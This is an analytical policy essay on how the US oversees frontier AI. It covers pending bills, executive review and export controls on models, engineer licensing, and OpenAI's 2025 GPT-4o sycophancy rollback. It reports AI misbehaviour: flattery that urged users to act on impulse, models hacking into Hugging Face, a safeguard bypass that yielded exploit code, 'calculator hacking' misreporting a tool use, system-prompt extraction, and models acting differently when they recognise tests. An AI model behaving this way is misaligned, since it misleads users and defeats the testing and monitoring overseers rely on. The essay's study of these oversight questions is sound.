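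Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A discussion draft followed. Maloy is a Republican, and Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the only one of the current bills with support from both parties.

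The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This is much closer to boiler repair, which has a common standard and an inspector who can stop the job. Developers also would not choose their own verifiers.

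The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The center could also require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

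Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given the pace of AI. The July FRONTIER Act would not have brought in its IVOs any faster. Both bills would give the Secretary emergency powers much sooner.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a true licence. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would use IVOs for the assessments. An IVO's negative finding would therefore carry more weight than under the FRONTIER Act.

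Frontier developers may need outside auditors before Congress acts, because the White House has given them until December 31 to hire them. The deadline will be an early test of whether enough qualified people exist.

None of the three bills has become law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, was pressing for a September committee session to amend and vote on the July bill. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that he also wanted new language on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, and would still need the President's signature or enough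 votes to override a veto.

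## US federal review of individual AI models in 2026

While these bills waited in Congress, the executive branch began to intervene in the release of individual AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released three days earlier, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Officials judged the models but did not certify the companies that made them. A boiler inspector also judges individual repairs, but works from a published code, deals with a certified company and signs a record.

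### The June executive order

By May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supplied versions with weaker safeguards, which let testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

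In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

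Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework allows a developer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and government choose together. Ordinary customers may therefore wait longer than 30 days.

The order says that nothing in this section of its text authorises a mandatory licence for AI models. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The order does not mention CAISI. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order.

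### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

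The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could produce the same exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

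Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

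Officials blamed Anthropic. One said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Another cited the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. S&P Global quoted Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI is the body that does such assessments.

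The government had some reason to worry about a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, because Anthropic itself said the underlying model was better at hacking than any other. Anthropic's argument that this particular hole exposed nothing dangerous is detailed and fairly convincing. But Anthropic wanted its product back, and the government has not published an evaluation that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's account.

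The Commerce Department had used "is informed" letters before. Such a letter tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product, and the chipmaker Nvidia received some in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) considered it new to apply export controls to an AI model and treat access to it as an export. Kessler said these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The letters are therefore quick to issue, but they are poorly suited to controlling domestic releases, because a developer that could verify nationality could have obeyed the same order and kept serving Americans.

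### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch. On June 26 OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It adds that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems.

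CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model broadly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

The review is voluntary under the executive order, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models after the competitor reportedly refused to pause. HSF Kramer also asked how voluntary the review could be after the export controls.

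### The unpublished framework of August

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). On August 4, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

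Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters, notably for another Axios *Scoop* (2026). The table combines their accounts with the text of the June order.

| Question | Known or reported | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | How officials define "state of the art" or "national security risk" |
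| Who reviews them? | The NSA director designates covered models; officials from several bodies take part; CAISI tested GPT-5.6 | Who has the final say, and CAISI's formal role |
| Against what criteria? | A classified test of cyber abilities | The test, the threshold and the results |
| For how long? | Up to 30 days | What happens if testers need longer or the developer changes the model |
| Who gets early access? | "Trusted partners" | Their names, and whether foreign governments qualify |
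| Can a developer appeal? | The order creates no enforceable rights | Whether the framework has any appeal procedure |

During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the government more likely to test the version customers will get, but leaves less time to fix any problems it finds.

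The framework exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, note that open models are less capable than the best closed ones. But if an open model reaches the hacking ability that worried officials about Mythos, it could be released without a review under this framework and spread too widely to be recalled.

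A coalition from left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. The White House has since turned to the companies as well as their models, setting a December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors.

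### How the review differs from accepting a boiler repair

Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and detailed hacking tests might help attackers. These risks are a reason to hide the questions but don't justify hiding the procedure. The order makes the test classified but does not require officials to keep the rest of the framework secret, so they could publish the kinds of attack they test for, who decides, and how a developer can respond.

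A repair company can read in the NBIC beforehand what an inspector will look for. If the inspector finds thin metal beside a patch, the company knows which rule it has broken and can replace the metal. Anthropic, by contrast, had to work out the government's objection from a demonstration and conversations, and could only guess what would satisfy officials.

A workable standard would also have to allow for safeguards that sometimes fail. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. If it blocked exactly 99% of attempts, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the rare successes give too little detail to help an attacker, so what each success reveals matters more than how many there are.

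Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. Such a scale could become part of a public code, but the government would need to check that developers had not written it to suit themselves.

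The lack of a record of who accepted a model is harder to excuse. If a boiler repair fails, investigators can see from Form R-1 who accepted it. The White House says its review of AI models grants no permission, so if someone later used a reviewed model to help attack a hospital, officials could say that the developer alone had decided to release the model.

### Should the law require approval before release?

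In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now runs what amounts to a licensing system. It accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can use such power secretly, for instance to give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or to delay a competitor of a company in which the president's family has invested. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

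Those election and investment examples are hypothetical, and two cases in one month are weak evidence of a settled licensing system. But the export controls did impose a licence requirement, and there was no published procedure Anthropic could use to get it lifted. The demand for disclosure and judicial review is sound even if officials acted in good faith in both cases.

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants Congress to make review compulsory. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) proposes that either CAISI or licensed private verifiers judge whether each new frontier model is safe to release, and that models that fail be kept off the market. Sexton also recommends that decisions to block a model be time-limited and as reversible as possible. Sexton criticises the July FRONTIER Act because it provides for emergency orders but does not include this safety judgement.

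Sexton also concedes that agencies can take years to act, and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing. The memo recommends at least $100 million a year. Compulsory review without that money would probably mean long delays or superficial tests. A legal deadline would help with the delays, but Congress would have to say whether a model could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline.

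*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI wants the government to set binding standards for developers, with independent checks on both specific AI systems and each developer's general practices. The government would do the checking at first, and approved private bodies could take over once there was a market for their services. This proposal is closer to the boiler system than a review of models alone would be, but it would still need a technical code, which nobody has written.

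Critics of approval before release worry about delay and about who would benefit. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The American Enterprise Institute argues for starting with compulsory transparency, and its argument also counts against detailed tests, which may go out of date quickly. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, pushed for a voluntary system because he thought mandatory licensing would lead to regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves (RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026)).

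Delay does harm, but GPT-5.6's 13-day delay would hardly have decided a technological race. An unpredictable delay is worse because customers cannot plan for it. Sacks's worry about regulatory capture applies at least as well to the system the White House chose. Three large developers commented on the draft framework, while companies that were not at the August meeting don't know what it contains. A public licensing rule would at least let small companies see and challenge the terms.

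### What testing a model finds, and what it misses

Testing an AI model can reveal an ability that its developer did not expect or did not report. A compliance audit could miss that ability if the developer's tests were too easy. CAISI can run its own tests on a version with weaker safeguards, much as a boiler inspector can put a gauge on the metal instead of relying on the company's measurements.

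But testers can miss things too. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The government still learned of another bypass within three days. The new classifier then changed the product that earlier testers had examined. If the framework has a rule for when such a change requires another review, it is not public.

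The order's test also covers only cyber abilities. A model could pass it and still give dangerous help with a biological weapon, and this could be missed unless other testers looked for it. A test of the model cannot show whether the developer protects the weights from theft, lets staff object to a release or reports incidents promptly. An auditor can check this by interviewing staff and reading records.

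The largest gap is models that developers use only internally. The order's 30-day access period is tied to a planned release, so there is no date to count from if the developer never plans to release the model. Such a model could still help an employee steal data, or break into another company's systems by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported three similar incidents, according to Forlini.

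A test of hacking skill would show that a model could do this, but not whether the developer's barriers would stop it. To find that out, someone has to examine how the developer isolates its models, who can give them internet access and who watches what they do. Reviewers could also test an internal model directly, but they would need a trigger other than release, such as the end of training or the first use by staff.

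## Licensing individual software and AI engineers

A boiler repair company may assign only welders who have passed a practical test, but US law sets no test for the people who train AI models or check them for dangerous abilities. Engineers have argued since the 1990s about whether states should license people who write software. A national exam for them ran for six years, but hardly anyone took it.

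### The professional engineering exam in software

US states license "professional engineers", who may sell engineering services to the public and put their seal on plans for buildings and roads. Candidates usually need an accredited degree, an exam on engineering fundamentals, four years of experience and a second exam in their own field. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, before a software exam existed. NCEES, the council that sets the exams for the state boards, introduced one in 2013.

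NCEES counted 81 candidates for its software engineering exam in the first five yearly sittings. It reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its board decided to drop the software exam after April 2019. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 people took the exam for the first time in April 2017, compared with 55 for naval architecture and 317 for chemical engineering.

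An NCEES official said the numbers were low because few software graduates were taking the general exam and because state boards weren't regulating software engineering, so people had little reason to go further. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association that had helped develop the software exam, also blamed the general exam, because many competent software engineers had not studied its subjects.

The lack of regulation probably mattered more. *Licensing professional software engineers* (2014) points out that many states let engineers work for manufacturers without a licence. A software engineer could therefore do almost any job in the industry without passing the exam, whereas a welder must pass a test to work on a boiler.

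### The dispute between the computing societies

Two professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, had worked together since 1993 on making software engineering a profession. They disagreed when Texas asked them for help with its licensing exam. ACM's council voted against licensing in May 1999 and left the joint committee a year later, while the IEEE Computer Society went on to support the exam.

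Texas officials told an ACM panel that they wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. The panel concluded that no test could assure it. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a statement of the ACM council's position, explains that "we do not have building codes for programs." Some panel members hoped that licensing would help the field mature, but the council thought the likely harm outweighed any benefit.

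A second ACM group studied safety-critical software, such as the programs in aircraft and medical implants. Its chairs, Knight and Leveson, reported in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that nearly everyone who wrote such software would be exempt from licensing because they worked for a company or the government. They also asked who should need a licence when designers, coders, testers and managers all contribute to one system. They doubted that a multiple-choice exam testing for minimal competence could measure skill in safety-critical work.

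They were right about the exemptions, as the exam's later history shows. Their objection to a minimum standard is less convincing, because the welder's test also sets a minimum and still keeps out people who cannot make a sound joint. However, welders have to make a joint to pass their test, whereas the software candidates only had to answer questions.

### Sharma's proposal for a licensed profession

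Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, revived the idea for AI in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Sharma would require anyone who builds commercial AI products to have a licence from a new federal board. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would be exempt because they do not sell to the public.

Sharma says AI engineering must include training models, but would let the board decide whether it also includes other work, such as compiling the data or testing the finished model. This leaves large gaps for frontier developers. The people who test for dangerous abilities might not need a licence, and a developer could argue that work on a model it uses only internally is research.

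The legal standard would be "customary care", as it is for doctors. A court would ask other AI engineers what competent members of the profession do, and a jury could not substitute its own view. An engineer who took a minority position would not be liable if responsible experts supported it. Members of the public could sue an engineer over harm even without a contract. Sharma expects employers to pay for engineers' insurance. Colleagues and the public could also complain to a disciplinary tribunal, which could fine engineers, restrict their work or revoke their licences.

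For large teams, Sharma draws on the 1981 collapse of the Hyatt Regency walkways in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming a colleague would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise make whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the choice of data to adversarial testing. That person's seal would be closer to the repair company's signature on Form R-1, which covers the whole job, than to a welder's mark on one joint.

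The proposal's main attraction is that it would help engineers refuse bad orders. For example, if the profession prohibited publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers do it. Sharma told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, that engineers could dissent without having to resign. R.G. Taylor knew that the Sultana needed a better repair, and a licence he could lose might have given him a reason to turn the captain down.

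### Objections and replies

The legal scholar Bryan Choi, whom Sharma cites, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because their field is new and they have not agreed on methods. Sharma replies that licensing would push them to agree, and that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work. This only partly answers Choi, because doctors can rely on trials that show whether a drug works.

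A standard of customary care also works only if the custom is good. If no developer runs a certain test, an engineer who skips it has met the standard. Because there are so few frontier developers, they would largely set the custom themselves. Sharma wants detailed written standards that are open to public scrutiny. Such standards would help, but someone would have to write them first, and they would improve safety even if engineers weren't licensed.

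Critics of licensing also say that professions use it to keep out competitors. US cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that professions do this and proposes a board with half its members from outside the profession. Antitrust law would be another check, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that state licensing boards can face antitrust claims.

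Weak enforcement may be the harder problem. Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards lack the staff and money to monitor doctors properly, and asks the government to fund the AI board well. She also suggests that a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards.

Others have made similar proposals. Since September 2023, NSPE (2023) has wanted people who design, develop or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the standards for professional engineers. It has since added people who deploy such AI. The surgeon Suskind (2025) called for an oath in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*. Sharma herself told Gosier in October 2026 that a law requiring licences would not be a quick fix, because professions grow out of people meeting and sharing what they know.

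### Testing an evaluator, and tracing a model's behaviour

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's computer network. An evaluator sets up practice networks, gives the model hacking tools and instructions, runs it many times and compares its score with the developer's threshold. A careless evaluator can get a low score from a dangerous model. If the model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts, an evaluator who runs it 10 times has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, compared with about 5% for 60 runs.

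An evaluator could prove on a sample, as a welder does, that they can get a model to perform at its full ability. Examiners would give the candidate a model whose abilities they had already measured thoroughly. If the model could solve 60 of 100 tasks and the candidate got it to solve only 20, the candidate would fail. A pass would go out of date faster than a welder's because steel behaves the same way from year to year, while a new model may need different tools and instructions to reach its full ability.

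The evaluator would sign a record of the model version, tools, instructions and number of attempts, so the developer could also trace the result to a person. If the developer later learned that an evaluator had been using broken tools, it could rerun that person's other evaluations, much as a repair company X-rays other joints with the same welder's mark. The developer would need to have kept the old models to do this.

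A model's behaviour is far harder to trace to one person. Suppose a model starts helping with requests it should refuse. One team has added examples of helpful medical answers to the training data, another has changed how training rewards refusals, and a third has removed a filter that blocked too many harmless questions. Each change might be safe without the other two.

The developer could find out which changes mattered by training the model with every combination of them. Three changes give 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024. Even eight full training runs of a frontier model would be too expensive, so the developer would have to rely on smaller experiments or educated guesses. There might also have been no mistake that a competent colleague would have noticed. A joint made by several welders is the sum of their separate passes, but a list of everyone who worked on a model would not show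 what each person had caused.

The nearest equivalent of the tested welder is the person who evaluates the model, rather than the engineer who trains it. Sharma's board might reasonably start with evaluators, though her definition may leave them out.

### Whose mark goes on an AI agent's work?

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading developers, so the engineer responsible for a piece of code often did not write it. In *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, Bellack (2026) compares this engineer to an architect, who stamps plans without ever having laid a brick. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, would take the builders' role. Engineers would need to learn to write specifications that do not mislead the agents and to check the results.

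Bellack thinks this makes licensing more suitable, partly because a junior engineer with a team of agents can do much more damage than one fixing small bugs by hand. But an architect usually takes more than a decade to get from starting college to holding a licence. An AI engineer who began training that long in 2016 would have started before researchers published the design behind today's language models.

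The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors already holds engineers responsible for whatever they sign and seal, including AI-assisted work. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) also requires engineers to keep detailed records of such work, including input and output data.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* shows how demanding that responsibility can be. In this ethics case, an engineer used an unfamiliar AI tool to draft plans for groundwater works, looked them over briefly and sealed them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. NSPE's review board ruled that the engineer had not been in "responsible charge", which requires involvement from conception to completion rather than only a review of the finished drawings.

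Few supervisors of AI agents could meet that standard. If agents write 8,000 lines of code in a day and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, reviewing one day's code takes 20 hours. An engineer could sign for that code and accept the blame for it without anyone having understood it.

*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that licensing law has no terms for what a licence certifies when the licensed person did not produce the work. Among other measures, it suggests making whoever signs AI-produced work strictly liable, meaning liable even when not at fault. This would discourage people from signing work they had not checked, but no engineer could pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe.

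The paper's other main suggestion is to certify particular ways of working with AI, much as ASME has companies prove a welding procedure separately from the machine's operator. A developer could test a combination of agent, instructions and automatic checks on sample jobs with planted faults. The agent would be an essential variable, meaning that switching to a different one would require a new test. The operator's mark would identify who had set up the job.

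Unlike a welding machine, which follows its settings, an AI agent chooses its own steps and may do something that no sample job required. Testing on sample jobs should work best where a separate check can reject bad results. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes AI that designs structures under the control of physics software, which immediately detects any violation of a load limit, and leaves final approval to human engineers. Code for training a model has no such check, since it can run without errors and still produce a model that behaves badly.

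### Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for decisions that many people had shared. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016, assigns responsibility to named executives. A regulator must approve each executive before he or she takes the job, and a written statement lists the executive's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the executive, but only if it proves that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. As introduced, the regime also required banks to certify each year that staff in other risky jobs were fit to do them, much as a repair company tests its own welders.

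In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier properly. The regulator could fine him without establishing who had written the faulty software.

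A frontier developer could name one executive to answer for its evaluations, another for the security of the weights, and a third for each decision to release a model or use it internally. Someone would then have formally accepted each model, which the White House review does not provide for. Each executive would remain responsible whether people or AI agents wrote the code. This suits frontier AI better than licensing every engineer, because nobody has to trace a model's behaviour to one person's work.

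It would still be hard to say what steps were reasonable. Bank regulators can judge this from detailed rules and long experience, while an AI executive could point out that competitors had run no more tests. A fine the size of Abarca's would also do little to deter someone whose shares might gain millions from a launch. A ban from the industry would be a stronger deterrent, but no US agency has the power to approve AI executives or withdraw that approval.

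## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: a model that changed after testing

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it had put into its chatbot ChatGPT in May 2024. The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, but the resulting model flattered its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from these accounts, which are fairly frank about the company's mistakes.

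### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, as a quick remedy, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts.

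OpenAI admits in its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such answers could harm people asking about their mental health.

The update involved new training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes related to memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

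Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change adds approval with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.95 to 0.87. If a second change adds another 0.3 to that weight, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.14 to 1.10. Testing either change separately would have found nothing wrong, because the honest answer still scores higher when the weight is 0.3.

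### The tests and the testers

OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly gave good results. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. A small number of users then tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different people, and they seemed to like it. But this kind of test relies on users' ratings, preferences and habits. Because OpenAI had just trained the model to win users' approval, the test could hardly have revealed that the model was too agreeable.

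OpenAI's expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But OpenAI had not told them to look for flattery. Its release process had no test for flattery either, even though the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

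OpenAI relied on its measurements when the best evidence was a few people's sense that something was wrong. Kickham's workers had made the opposite mistake at Loy-Lange, where they judged by sight and touch when they needed a gauge.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was the testers' judgement. It began adding tests for flattery, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI is accountable only to itself for keeping these promises. The new tests also cover a fault OpenAI already knows about, and the next bad update may have a different one.

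### Six things that can change after release

Retraining is only one way to change a model that people already use.

| What changes | Who changes it | Would an outsider know? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | Only if the developer announces it or users notice different behaviour |
| System prompt | The developer, or a business building its own product on the model | Rarely, unless the company publishes the prompt or someone extracts it |
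| Tools, such as web search | The developer, a business customer or the user | Often for a new tool, but seldom for a change to an existing one |
| Safeguards, such as filters on requests | Mostly the developer | Sometimes, from an announcement or newly blocked requests; a looser filter is harder to notice |
| Memory of earlier conversations | The developer designs it, and each user's conversations fill it | The feature is public, but its effect on one person's answers is not |
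| Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) | A customer, or anyone with a copy of the weights | The developer may know if it happens on its own service; few others would |

OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little information about the changes. A hospital that evaluated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Wednesday could therefore have been using a different model under the same name by Friday.

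The system prompt is even quicker to change. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its prompt and compared it with the one OpenAI used after the rollback. An auditor should be able to learn what a company has changed without relying on tricks like this.

Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system for detecting misuse that stores data on infrastructure the customer controls. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. Anthropic also said that some abuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic, so the interim arrangement presumably made detection harder. Outsiders knew about the change because Anthropic disclosed it.

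OpenAI found cases in which a user's stored memories made the model's flattery worse, although it had no evidence that they generally did so. An evaluator who opens a new account for each test would miss those cases.

### A thinning tank and a flattering model

Boilers and pressure vessels also change after an inspection. Their steel corrodes, and owners may raise the pressure or alter the design. But most damage comes from mechanisms that engineers understand, and an inspector can check the metal's thickness against a fixed minimum. AI developers have no comparable measurement to predict what a change to a model will do.

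The patch that Kickham welded into Loy-Lange's tank was 0.250 inch thick when new and needed to be at least 0.2204 inch, so it had 0.0296 inch to spare. It lost about 0.034 inch in four and a half years, or roughly 0.0076 inch a year. If it thinned steadily, it would have reached the minimum after about 3.9 years, in late 2016. Someone who measured it after two years would have found about 0.235 inch and could have calculated that it had slightly less than two years left.

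That forecast could still have been wrong, because a gauge can miss the thinnest spot and steel can crack without thinning. But the owner would at least have known what to measure and when to worry.

OpenAI knew exactly what it was adding with the thumbs-up signal, but no formula predicts how many flattering answers a reward signal of a given weight will produce. The company could have counted such answers before the release, but only if someone had thought of flattery, decided how to distinguish it from encouragement, and chosen how much was too much. Thinking of it was probably the hardest part, because the same change could have made the model worse in some other way. Even a change plan of the kind the FDA approves would have helped only if it had included a test for flattery.

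The closest equivalent to a gauge is a newer method that simulates a release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how the company takes recent conversations from users who allow it, removes the old model's answer and has the new model write another. The share of bad answers gives an estimate of how often they will occur after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most ordinary tests provide little evidence about this rate because their questions do not represent normal use.

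Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the method to forecast how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur in the model, and recorded the forecasts. It also made forecasts for earlier models after the fact. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the forecast was 30 bad answers in 100,000, for example, the true number would be between 20 and 45 about half the time. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. OpenAI attributes many of them to imperfect imitation of real conditions; for example, a web search may return different results when it is repeated later.

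The method can also reveal faults that nobody has listed. An automated search of the simulated answers would have found "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search. This was the only new kind of misconduct OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

A simulation would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, which was common enough for OpenAI to notice within two days. Simulation is much less useful for rare faults, because it cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had each sent only one message, a fault at that rate would have appeared 2,500 times a week.

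The simulation also estimates how often a model deceives its users, but nobody has a way to calculate what rate is acceptable. For Loy-Lange's tank, engineers could calculate the minimum thickness from its dimensions, material and pressure.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models can often recognise a test and may then behave differently from how they behave in use, whereas a steel plate is equally thick whether or not an inspector is looking at it. Britain's AI Security Institute has seen models do this in its own testing, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties people rely on to monitor models are weakening.

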